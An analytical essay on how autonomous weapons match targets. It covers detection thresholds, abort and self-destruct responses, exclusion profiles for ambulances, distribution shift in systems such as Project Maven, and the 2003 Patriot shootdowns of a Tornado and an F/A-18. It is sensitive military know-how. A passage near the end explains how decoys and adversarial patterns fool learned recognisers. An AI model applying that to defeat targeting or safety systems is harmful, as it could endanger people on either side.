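A weapon with a single threshold may keep losing a real target it is tracking. In the example, a target's score falls below 3 on half of the looks. Engineers often prevent this by using two thresholds, a higher one to start tracking and a lower one to stop. If the weapon starts tracking at 3 and stops at 1, it loses a target on only about one look in 44.

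The drawback is that the weapon then keeps following an object on evidence that would have been too weak to start following it. Suppose a tank passes behind a building and a lorry with an average score of 1.5 comes out on the other side. The lorry would pass the starting threshold on only 7% of looks but the stopping threshold on 69%, so the weapon may go on following it as if it were the tank. Requiring a new match at the higher threshold just before impact would reduce this risk, but the weapon would also abandon more real targets at the last moment.

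A timeout sets how long the weapon can go without a match before it abandons the target. If the limit is too short, the weapon loses targets that disappear briefly behind a hill. If it is too long, the weapon acts on old information. A vehicle travelling at 40 km/h can be anywhere within about 110 metres of its last known position after ten seconds, an area of about 4 hectares. After thirty seconds the area is nine times as large.

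Timeouts can also end the whole search. A speaker at the ICRC's meeting said that some sea mines shut down after a maximum number of weeks, while others stay active until their batteries run out. Nobody could communicate with the mines the speaker described once they were in place, so a timer was the only way to end the search without physically removing them. The Article 36 paper points out that a weapon may be in flight for much longer than it is allowed to strike. Its users can turn on the search for only part of the journey, so the weapon looks for targets fewer times but keeps the same range.

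### Designed responses to a lost match

When the weapon gives up on a match, it needs something else to do. Designers have several options, and many weapons combine them.

| Response | Advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Avoids a strike on weak evidence | The target may escape or attack |
| Keep searching | Gives the weapon another chance | Each further look may cause a false alarm |
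| Continue to the last known position | Can hit a target that has gone silent | Someone else may be there by then |
| Take another target | Makes use of the weapon | Users usually have less evidence about the second target |
| Alert an operator | A person may know things the sensor can't detect | Requires time and a working link |
| Self-destruct, deactivate or ditch | Prevents a later strike | The mechanism can fail, and an explosion or crash may cause harm |

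A weapon's physical design limits how it can respond to a weak, lost or contradicted match. In a 2015 robotics competition described at the ICRC's meeting, operators supervised robots that walked and used tools. Such a robot can stop and wait for instructions when something unexpected happens, but a bomb in the air can't stop, so its designers have to choose where it goes.

**The Harpy** aborts its attack if the radar stops emitting before impact, then goes back to circling and searching, according to Watts and Bode. This makes sense because the signal is its only evidence of what it is attacking. Some other anti-radar missiles store the radar's position and continue towards it after the signal stops. They can destroy a radar that has shut down, but if a mobile radar has moved away, they may hit whatever is now in its place.

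A weapon that aborts its attack may still achieve its purpose. A radar that stays off can't guide missiles at aircraft, which may be all the commander needs for an hour or two. Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, a similar weapon, also resumes circling when its target switches off. Officials from its developer told reporters that it could loiter for more than 500 km in case the radar came back on, or about two and a half hours at the average speed implied by its published range and endurance.

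IAI, the Israeli manufacturer, has given later versions of the Harpy other responses. If the Harpy NG can't find its designated target, it explodes on a secondary one or crashes in a predetermined area, according to Ynetnews' *The missile that looks like a UAV*. Watts and Bode say users can program this choice. The smaller Mini Harpy carries a camera as well as a radio sensor. When the sensor detects a radar, the camera can show the object to an operator, who decides whether to approve the attack. The operator can also use the camera to follow the radar if it transmits for only a few seconds at a time. IAI also advertises a fully autonomous mode for the Mini Harpy.

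Most of this information comes from manufacturers and press reports. Watts and Bode warn that their catalogue is indicative, and that armed forces may not use every feature a weapon has. Readers can learn from a brochure that a weapon has an abort function, but not how often it works or how late in the dive it can still turn the weapon away.

The SPICE-250 is an Israeli guided bomb with a 75 kg warhead and a glide range of up to 100 km. A person usually assigns it a target before release. The bomb then compares camera images with three-dimensional models of the target and is supposed to pick it out from other vehicles. A journalist asked Gideon Weiss, a manager at its manufacturer Rafael, whether the bomb would choose a secondary target if it couldn't find the first. According to SDQuebec's *Israel’s Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs* (2019), Weiss answered that this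 was a matter of "user-defined policies and rules of engagement". Users also define the required probability of recognition. The bomb could not yet select a secondary target automatically, but Rafael might add this feature if enough customers were interested.

The bomb's response to a failed match therefore depends on its settings and software as well as its hardware. Two air forces could buy the same bomb and set different recognition thresholds, and a later software update could add a response that the bomb didn't have when they bought it. Predicting its behaviour requires the technical description, the settings and the software version.

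Switching to a secondary target also makes the threshold less reliable. Suppose intelligence gives odds of 9 to 1 that the vehicle at the expected place is the assigned target. With the threshold of 2 from the earlier example, a match multiplies those odds by about 37, so the vehicle is almost certainly the target. If the bomb finds nothing there and searches an area where one vehicle in a hundred is a target, a match at the same threshold is right only 27% of the time. A designer who allows secondary targets would need a stricter threshold for them, or separate intelligence about where they are.

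**Sensor-fuzed submunitions** have much less time. Artillery shells such as the German SMArt 155 and the Swedish-French BONUS each release two submunitions above the target area, which scan the ground as they fall. A submunition that finds no match before it gets too low can't resume searching, so its designers have to decide whether it should explode without a target or lie on the ground with a live warhead.

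The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions makes this design choice part of the law. It bans most weapons that scatter small bomblets, many of which don't explode on impact and can kill people later. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than 4 kg, can detect and attack a single target, and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. Self-deactivation means that an essential part, such as a battery, runs down permanently, though the submunition still contains explosive. If each safeguard failed 2% of the time and the failures were independent, one unused submunition in 2,500 would remain live. The true rate would be higher if a hard landing could damage both safeguards at once.

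Self-destruction can also limit the harm from shots that miss. The C-RAM system fires rounds that destroy themselves in the air if they don't hit anything, so that they don't fall on people below.

### "Strike *x* unless *y* is near"

These responses depend on losing the match, but a match can stay good after the reasons for a strike disappear. If a bus stops beside a hostile radar during a Harpy's dive, the radar signal doesn't change, so nothing in the weapon's program triggers an abort. A weapon would need a second profile to react to the bus.

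Some of the proposals mentioned earlier would have a weapon strike *x* unless *y*, such as an ambulance, is near. This exclusion profile is meant to let the weapon respond to changes that the commander couldn't foresee at launch. Designers would have to define "near", which adds another threshold. With a limit of 100 metres, an ambulance 99 metres away would stop the attack, but one 101 metres away would not.

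An exclusion profile can produce both false negatives and false positives. If it detects 80% of ambulances, the other 20% have no protection from it. If it wrongly identifies 2% of ordinary vehicles as ambulances, and each target has 20 vehicles around it, the weapon will needlessly call off a third of its attacks. Users who find that unacceptable may raise the threshold for recognising an ambulance, which leaves more real ambulances unprotected.

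Moyes also objects in the Article 36 paper that exclusion profiles reverse, in practice, the legal presumption that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary. An exclusion profile protects only those who give off the right signature, so civilians bear the burden of identifying themselves. Moyes fears for the status of the red cross and red crescent if it becomes known that displaying them automatically stops certain weapons. This is a difficulty for Hinck and colleagues' proposal to make medical emblems visible to radar and infrared sensors, although an emblem gives no protection from these weapons if their sensors cannot detect it.

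Another objection is that the weapon is harder to predict, because the commander has to understand two profiles and how they interact in a particular place. Moyes argues that adding more exclusions makes the weapon much like one that changes its target profile during use.

Moyes's broadest objection is that commanders might come to rely on the weapon to notice civilians and then use it in places they know less about, over larger areas or for longer. If an exclusion profile prevented 80% of accidental strikes on ambulances but led commanders to launch five times as many attacks, the weapons would hit as many ambulances as before. Moyes gives no evidence that commanders would do this, and the effect could be smaller. But better sensors wouldn't solve the problem, because they would give commanders more confidence in the weapon and so encourage them to use it more widely.

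He suggests that commanders could keep some of the benefit by assuming, when they estimate the likely harm to civilians, that the exclusion profile will not work. If the attack is acceptable on that assumption, the profile can only prevent further harm. This answers most of his objections if commanders follow the rule under pressure. Moyes attaches a similar condition to the ship's missile defence that stops firing for passing aircraft. The crew must not use this feature as a reason to leave the system on all the time or to supervise it less closely.

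### Which default is safe?

For a loitering munition, the safest response to a weak match is usually to hold fire and look again. A strike can't be undone, but the munition can return to the same object a minute later and lose little except fuel. A ship under missile attack can't wait that long. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 15 km in 50 seconds, including 6 km in the 20 seconds the crew might take to answer an alert.

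Let *F* be the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from failing to strike a real target. Striking causes less expected harm than holding fire when the probability that the object is a target exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a wrong strike by a loitering munition is ten times as bad as a missed target, the munition should strike only when that probability is above about 91%. When a ship's system raises a false alarm and the surrounding sea and sky are empty, it wastes some ammunition. If *M* is a hundred times as large as *F*, the system should fire at anything with more than about a 1% chance of being a missile.

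If an airliner may be nearby, and shooting it down would be as bad as losing the ship, the probability required for the ship to fire rises from 1% to 50%. Firing in doubt is safe only when the crew has good reason to think that nothing else could match, and wartime accidents with missile defences have occurred where this condition was not met. The right default can also change during a single attack. When the missile is far away, waiting for another look adds little risk, and the system can keep tracking and alert the crew. In the last few seconds, waiting is the same as not firing. A system could lower its threshold as the missile approaches, but the crew would then find it harder to predict when it will fire.

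Holding fire can also be harmful when the weapon is a loitering munition. Aircraft may be flying towards an air-defence radar because their commander expects the munition to suppress it, and their crews could die if the munition abandons its attack. The commander can reduce that risk by sending more munitions or delaying the aircraft, whereas a ship's captain has fewer alternatives once a missile is approaching.

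A weapon that leaves the decision to an operator still needs a default for when nobody answers. The Mini Harpy's supervised mode requires the operator's approval for a strike, so a broken link should prevent the attack. SDQuebec reports that the SPICE-250's operator can abort the attack or redirect the bomb until a few seconds before impact. If that is the only control, the attack goes ahead when the link breaks. US policy requires a weapon that can't complete its attack within the intended time and area to stop or obtain further operator input.

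At the ICRC's meeting, a participant asked what the Trophy system would do if it were on an unmanned vehicle and lost contact with its operator. The speaker replied that nobody should use it where communications are unreliable, and that an operator would be accountable for letting it continue without a link. Other participants asked whether missile defences work too fast for people to intervene. A speaker answered that C-RAM operates only for limited periods. This limits how many mistakes the system can make, but doesn't give the operator more time to stop a particular shot.

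## Why do matching rules fail in conditions they were not built for?

The error rates in the earlier examples hold only if the objects around the weapon look as its designers expected and occur in the expected proportions. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was built and tested and those in which it is used. An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike those the designers worked with.

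*Known Unknowns*, a 2021 report by Arthur Holland Michel for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, argues that an autonomous system performs as intended only if the data it collects resemble the data its developers used, and that war makes such data hard to obtain. On the report's release, Holland Michel called the failures of these systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", according to UNIDIR. "Unforeseeable" is a little strong, because anyone could have predicted snow in Ukraine in February, for instance, though not which objects software would misidentify in it.

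### Appearance, mix and meaning

Weather, viewing angle, damage or new equipment can make an object look different from the designers' examples. Project Maven, a US military programme that began in 2017, uses software to find objects in drone and satellite images. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the software failed to recognise tanks, identify objects in snow or tell an intact tank from one without its turret. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the programme, described these failures in an interview with The Wire China.

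Radar signatures are just as changeable. Zhou and colleagues list a vehicle's moving parts, its equipment and materials, partial cover, and the radar's resolution as sources of variation. When these vary, images of one type of vehicle differ more from each other, and images of different types become harder to tell apart.

The mix of objects can also change while each object looks the same as before. If civilians start fleeing along a road, a weapon monitoring it will sense many more civilian vehicles, and the same false-alarm probability will produce more false alarms. In the podcast episode *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes an argument she has heard for accepting weaker software in a war at sea. According to this argument, once merchant ships have had time to leave a section of ocean, nearly everything still there is hostile, so the software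 only needs to detect that something is present. The argument fails if a ferry misses the warning to leave or friendly ships enter the area.

A signature can come to mean something different when the objects that produce it are put to a new use. Suppose an army hides rocket launchers inside a common model of civilian lorry. The sensors still measure these lorries accurately, but some of them are now targets. If planners add the model to the target profile, the weapon will match every lorry of that model, including those that carry food. If 5 lorries in 50 hold launchers, nine in ten of those matches are wrong. No threshold can separate the lorries with launchers from the others, because they all have the same signature. The same problem arises with armoured vehicles that serve both combat units and medical teams.

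Colijn and Podar (2025) mention new uniforms and revised legal definitions as further examples in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a paper for the campaign group Encode Justice. When a new uniform is introduced, soldiers look different, and the old uniform may no longer identify a soldier. Records of places also go out of date. The Iranian school that a Tomahawk missile hit in February 2026 stood on ground that had been part of a naval compound until some time between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times.

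### What a shift does to the error rates

In the scoring example, non-targets score 0 on average, targets score 3 on average, and an area holds 10 targets among 1,000 objects. Throughout the table, the weapon and its threshold of 2 stay the same, and only what the weapon encounters changes.

| Change | Targets matched | False alarms | Share of matches that are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 of 10 | 23 | 27% |
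| Non-targets score 1 point higher | 8.4 of 10 | 157 | 5% |
| Targets score 1 point lower | 5.0 of 10 | 23 | 18% |
| Five times as many non-targets | 8.4 of 10 | 113 | 7% |
| Five ordinary lorries become launchers | 8.5 of 15 | 22 | 28% |

If the lorries in a new area are larger or run hotter than those in the tests, non-targets might score a point higher. The share of non-targets that passes the threshold then rises from 2.3% to 15.9%, and false alarms rise from about 23 to about 157. Nineteen in twenty matches are wrong, although the weapon has not changed since it passed its tests.

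Raising the threshold to 3 brings false alarms back down to 23, but the weapon finds only 5 targets instead of 8. The two averages are now 2 points apart instead of 3. This puts the weapon on a worse ROC curve, so no threshold can restore its original performance. Constant-false-alarm-rate detection doesn't help either, because it adjusts to the noise around an object, not to the objects' scores.

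A strict threshold is also less reliable than its tested error rate suggests. The same one-point shift multiplies false alarms by 7 at a threshold of 2, by 17 at a threshold of 3 and by 43 at a threshold of 4. The strictest setting still produces the fewest false alarms, about 1.3 per search, but users would have expected 0.03 from the tests. Such a low rate depends on non-targets with unusually high scores, and testers see very few of those.

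Some of these failures are easier to notice than others. When non-targets score higher, the total number of matches rises from about 31 to about 166, which anyone counting them would notice. When targets score lower, the weapon finds fewer of them, and a missed target leaves no record. The failure with hidden launchers is even harder to notice, because the share of correct matches stays about the same while the weapon misses more than two targets in five.

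The remedies differ too. If objects look different, engineers need new examples. If the mix has changed, the commander needs a new estimate of what is in the area, and probably a stricter threshold or a smaller area. If a signature has changed its meaning, someone has to learn this from another source, because the sensor data contain no sign of it.

### Features that nobody chose

An engineer can foresee that a hand-written limit on engine heat will cause trouble in a hot desert, but nobody can read a learned system's features in that way. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes brittleness as a rapid loss of performance outside the training data, including after changes that a person would expect not to matter.

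One cause is shortcut learning. Training reinforces any feature that separates the classes in the examples, whether or not it belongs to the target. In Shaya's radar experiments, a network that saw only the ground around each vehicle identified the correct vehicle type out of 40 in 76% of cases in the scenes it had trained on. In new scenes, where the ground was little help in identifying the vehicle, its accuracy fell to 7%.

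Even with most of the background hidden, accuracy fell from 95% in the training scenes to the 31% mentioned earlier, nearly as large a loss as with whole images. The square Shaya left around each vehicle included some ground, so the test doesn't isolate the vehicle's own signature, and the cause of the remaining loss is unclear.

Infrared detection software has a similar weakness. Targets only a few pixels across offer little detail to learn from, and *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) attributes poor results on new datasets partly to the software learning shortcuts that work only within one dataset.

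Ordinary testing tends to hide these failures. Colijn and Podar describe the usual practice, in which developers split one dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other. Both parts were collected in the same places and weather, with the same sensors, so the test measures performance only in the conditions used for training. Shaya points out that radar images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, so a random split can put one in the training set and its near-copy in the test set.

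Field trials can also mislead. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine a weapon trained on data from many climates but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. Each time the developers adjust it to do better in those trials, they may make it worse in the tropics, even though the training data covered the tropics. The example is hypothetical, and the paper reports no measurements of this effect.

### High confidence in wrong answers

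A shift also makes the system's confidence estimates wrong. In the original scoring example, calibrated software reports a 90% chance that an object is a target when the object scores about 3.8. If the average non-target score rises from 0 to 1, the true chance at that score falls to 26%, but the software still reports 90% because it uses the old averages.

A matching rule can assign its highest confidence to inputs far outside the designers' data. An object that scores 8 is five standard deviations above the average target, so it is almost certainly neither a target nor any familiar kind of non-target. But the likelihood ratio compares only these two possibilities, and the resulting odds that the object is a target are about 3 million to 1. Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires a separate check, which a designer can add.

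*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) cites an experiment in which neural networks identified pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines as animals and everyday objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. The researchers had generated these pictures to fool the networks, so the result doesn't show how often such errors occur by chance. Scharre's concern is that the errors are alien to people, which makes it hard for a user to predict when the next one will occur.

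Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an algorithm that was supposed to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. An executive of a military sensor company presented it in October 2020. In the demonstration video, it marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Soldiers can watch for such errors once testing has revealed them, but Holland Michel is more worried about errors that never came up in testing, such as an infrared sensor mistaking a cluster of hot radiators for a group of people.

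### The US Air Force experiment and Project Maven

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an Air Force experiment that, by coincidence, produced almost the same pair of figures as the calculation above. The main public account is Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) summarised that month.

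An experimental target-recognition program performed well when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, with a view from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90%.

The 90% was the program's estimate of its own accuracy, not a success rate that testers had measured earlier. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it's unclear from the Defense One account which change mattered most. The account also doesn't give the number of trials. The case is good evidence that a program can be badly wrong while estimating its accuracy as high, but it tells us little about how often this happens.

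Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Developers of driverless cars can film pedestrians from any angle, but nobody can film Chinese or Russian missiles from any angle they like. Armed forces have plenty of images from viewpoints they have used before, but few from others.

A change in viewing angle alone can greatly reduce accuracy, as Shaya's radar measurements showed. Training on more varied data does not always fix this, because it can lower accuracy when the number of images is limited. In a test on views from 45 degrees above the horizontal, training on views from 30 degrees gave 71% accuracy. When Shaya replaced half of the training images with views from 15 degrees, accuracy fell to 64%.

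Project Maven's first algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan in 2018 they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. The algorithms improved, but models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores in Ukraine fell to between 10% and 30%. The scores began to recover after the team gathered new satellite images of Russian tanks and contractors retrained the algorithms.

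Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects overall but fewer than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

None of these figures comes from a controlled experiment. The objects, cameras and definitions of success may have differed from place to place, and much of the detail comes from one journalist's interviews. But the drops are so large and consistent that differences in counting are unlikely to explain them all.

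People also had time to examine Maven's detections, notice that they were poor and have the software retrained. *Point, click, destroy* describes the effort involved: a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and the team cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for Ukraine. An autonomous weapon in flight allows no time for such work and keeps the algorithm it was launched with. Manson says in the podcast with Bateman that attempts to put automatic target recognition on drones have not succeeded so far, partly because the software is difficult to fit to many different drones.

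### Results from 2025 and 2026

Better networks have narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions but have not closed it. In the radar test with new scenes, published accuracy for networks that use ordinary brightness images ranges from 13% to 34%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Pretraining on radar images has not clearly helped. Shaya's radar-pretrained model scored 17% in the new scenes, compared with 23% for a network pretrained on photographs, but the test's creators found a small advantage for radar pretraining.

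In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained an infrared vehicle detector on three collections of drone images and tested it on two others. The detector scored 51 out of 100 on the collection filmed from a viewpoint much like that of the training images. It scored 26 on the other, which was filmed from a height of only 5 to 20 metres, so its vehicles looked larger and appeared at different angles. The score combines how many vehicles a detector finds, how precisely it locates them and how few false detections it makes.

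The team then used an image generator to turn colour images of the new places into artificial infrared images, and added these to the training data. The scores rose to 60 and 38, and more varied artificial images added about 3 points to the lower one. Training on real infrared images from the same places still worked better. A colour photograph doesn't show whether a lorry's engine has been running, so the artificial image may be wrong about engine heat, which infrared weapons often use to detect targets. The method also requires colour images of the area in advance, which a force may not have.

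The best result under a shift is probably the 88% that Camus and colleagues reached on real radar images by combining two simulators. But their developers knew which ten vehicle types to simulate. It seems that engineers can manage a large shift when they know what is coming and can model it. The scene-change test is closer to the situation of a weapon whose users don't know where it will fight next year.

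### When someone causes the deviation on purpose

Unlike the weather, an opponent studies a weapon to find its weak points. Camouflage makes targets look less like their profile, decoys imitate that profile, and adversarial patterns are markings designed to cause errors in a particular kind of software.

Camouflage still works against automatic targeting. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that the technology catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are all camouflaged. He thinks it suits large offensives, in which vehicles are out in the open. The same recognition system can therefore perform well or poorly in the same month and on the same front, depending on what the other side is doing.

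Decoys reduce a weapon's accuracy more than ordinary clutter does. If an opponent adds 50 decoys to the area in the scoring example and they score just like targets, the weapon matches 42 of them at a threshold of 2. The share of its matches that are real targets then falls from 27% to 12%. Raising the threshold removes ordinary non-targets, but it rejects decoys and targets in equal proportion, so it doesn't separate the two.

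Learned systems can be fooled in stranger ways. In an experiment described in Popular Science, a paper label reading "iPod" made a network classify an apple as an iPod. In *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), patterns designed on one set of infrared images also fooled person detectors on other sets, with success rates from about 18% to 96%.

A tested error rate is an average over the objects in the test, so the error rate in use can be much higher if an opponent deliberately chooses configurations the weapon fails to recognise. Suppose a weapon recognises a type of vehicle in 19 of 20 common configurations and always fails on the twentieth. If the test includes all 20 equally often, the weapon misses 5% of targets. If the enemy discovers which configuration fails and uses it for every vehicle, the weapon misses all of them.

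Opponents also learn something from each strike about what the weapon responds to, so using it changes the conditions it will face next. Scharre notes that an enemy can exploit behaviour simply because it is predictable. Designers therefore face an awkward trade-off, because the features that let a commander anticipate what a weapon will do can also help an observant enemy anticipate it.

How much this matters depends on the opponent. Fooling a sensor takes effort, and something that hides a vehicle from infrared may not hide it from radar. An irregular force with a few lorries may never find a configuration that the matching rule gets wrong. A capable state has the means and motive to look for one, so a low error rate in peacetime trials is weak evidence of how the weapon would perform against it.

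### The same mistake across a fleet

Unlike soldiers, who each judge for themselves, weapons of the same type usually run the same software. Scharre argues that a flaw in one is therefore likely to be present in all the others, and that armed forces should consider how much damage every weapon of that type could do at once, which he calls the aggregate damage potential. The damage a single weapon could do depends on its warhead, ammunition, speed and range, and on how long it takes someone to stop it.

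Suppose a force launches 100 weapons, and each has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong object. On average, one will do so. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is less than one in ten million. Now suppose the errors all have a common cause, such as a kind of fog that is present on 1% of days and makes every weapon attack the wrong object. The average is still one error per 100 weapons launched, but on the days with fog all 100 weapons attack the wrong objects.

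In trials on clear days, the only difference between these two forces would be that the second looked perfect. Buying more weapons doesn't spread the risk either when they all share a flaw. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, a problem nobody had found in testing.

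The damage a wrong match can cause depends on how many attacks the weapon can make without a person's approval. Scharre compares the Harpy, which can make at most one wrong attack, with a hypothetical drone that carries several missiles and hunts radars by itself. The drone could keep attacking the wrong objects until it ran out of ammunition. If a person has to approve each attack, the same flaw produces at most one bad strike, provided that the person notices the error.

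Commanders can reduce the shared risk by launching weapons in small groups and checking the results before sending more, and by mixing weapons with different sensors. Mixing different software on the same sensor may help less than it seems to, because two networks trained on similar data can learn the same shortcut, as both of Shaya's did. After the first failure, one correction can repair a whole fleet that shares software, but it comes too late for anyone already hit and can't fix weapons that are out of contact once launched.

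### Do people cope any better?

People make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions too, and supporters of military AI often point this out. Lawfare lists American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and 10 civilians in 2021. Scharre gives the example of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Its pilots lost their airspeed readings, misread what the aircraft was doing and stalled a plane that had been flying normally.

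*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that one member of the Maven team believed the civilians killed in 2021 would have lived if the military had adopted the software sooner. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident, said an algorithm would never have taken that shot and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". *Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the view of a drone that was about to strike. Maven detected the man in the same video in less than a second.

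That is a real advantage, and software doesn't get tired. But a single video, chosen because a person had been slow, doesn't show how often the software sees a shepherd where there is none. Long after the military began using Maven in Ukraine, the system still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre examined. In the Pentagon data, analysts correctly identified 84% of objects, and Maven identified 60%.

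Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather, but Air Force Times gives no figure for the analysts in the same weather. If the analysts' accuracy fell from 84% to 75%, people cope with unfamiliar conditions much better than the software does, but if it fell to 25%, they have no advantage. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had no human baseline and struggled to establish whether the algorithms were better or worse than people. Team members also objected that the comparison was unfair, since software can search areas too large for any analyst.

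A useful test would give trained analysts and the software the same images, time and background information. It would cover familiar conditions first, then conditions new to both, such as another climate, damaged vehicles and a different mix of traffic. Both could answer "don't know". The researchers would compare missed targets at an equal rate of false alarms, and measure how much each side's performance fell between the two sets of conditions. They would also record whether errors fell on the same images, because analysts who misjudge different images can correct one another, but copies of a program all misjudge the same ones.

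Analysts may also share errors, especially if they have the same training and faulty intelligence, so the test would have to measure whether they do. It should also include people who work with the software, because that is how armed forces use Maven. A separate team should be allowed to change the targets' appearance after seeing the first results, since a real enemy would. If the software still kept more of its accuracy than the analysts did, that result would support the claim that machines would make fewer mistakes in war much better than a video of one shepherd does.

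## What have accidents and combat use shown?

Armed forces seldom publish how often their weapons hit the wrong target, but they do investigate when they shoot down their own aircraft. Most well-documented cases therefore involve air and missile defences. Most of these are supervised systems, Scharre's term for machines that keep operating on their own unless a person stops them.

UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) defines an accident as a failure that causes unintended harm to people. It lists unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure, along with coding errors and malfunctions, so a weapon can fail even when all its parts work.

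### The Tornado, March 2003

The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's own. The main public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

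Patriot's target profile for anti-radiation missiles included flight path, other characteristics and the lack of a reply to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The criteria were very broad because they had to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them when it began its descent, at about 18,000 feet. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq. If Iraq lacked most of the missiles the broad profile covered, a tighter one would have missed few real threats.

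Like the exclusion profiles described earlier, the IFF reply protected only aircraft that gave the right signal. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about. Ground staff had checked the IFF before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The board thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and found that some failures of this kind might not show in the cockpit.

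The battery sent an encrypted challenge and got no answer. It couldn't use the simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft shared, because nobody had loaded the codes. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. But they may have made no difference that night, since a power failure could have disabled both modes.

The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them on their radar display. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had included little about false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider airspace.

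The board concluded that if the crew had waited a little longer, Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet and spared it, because the jet's flight path was changing. The crew could not have known this, and if the missile had been real, they could have been killed while waiting.

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command instead attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, the device that answers IFF challenges, and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. The British board treated the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. The others included Patriot's classification criteria, its rules of engagement and flight routes that took no account of where the batteries were.

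Both findings can be true, since a working transponder would have prevented the strike, but they suggest different fixes. The British recommendations included an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. Britain couldn't change the Patriot system, so the board asked British liaison officers to follow up on what the Americans did.

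### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado was lost, Patriot units switched their launchers to standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley is a US Army engineering psychologist who has worked with air defence systems for more than 35 years.

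On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. In Hawley's account, an officer at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The officer only wanted them to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, this was in effect an order to fire. Hawley thinks the interceptor switched on its seeker near the end of its flight, searched for the ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

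US Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different sequence of events. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which labelled its path a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was under attack. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

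The summary doesn't explain how a jet could look like a much faster missile. In Hawley's version this problem doesn't arise, because the track came from interference rather than the jet. Hawley led the Army's later study of how crews worked with Patriot, but he had also been warning against the automatic mode since 1992 and so had a position to defend. He also says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, whereas Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. Both could be true if commanders rejected the board's recommendation.

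In either version, the second battery's report may have added little evidence. Suppose there is one real missile for every 4,000 other tracks, and a report from one battery multiplies the odds of a real missile by 37, as a match at a threshold of 2 does in the scoring example. One report raises the chance of a real missile to about 1%, and a second, independent report raises it to about 25%. But if both batteries are reacting to the same interference, the chance stays at about 1%, even if the second report makes the crews more confident.

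UNIDIR calls a system "tightly coupled" when there is no slack between one event and the next. The standby rule, a safeguard adopted after the first accident, introduced some slack. But it also helped cause the second accident, because it meant that an order that sounded like preparation could trigger a launch.

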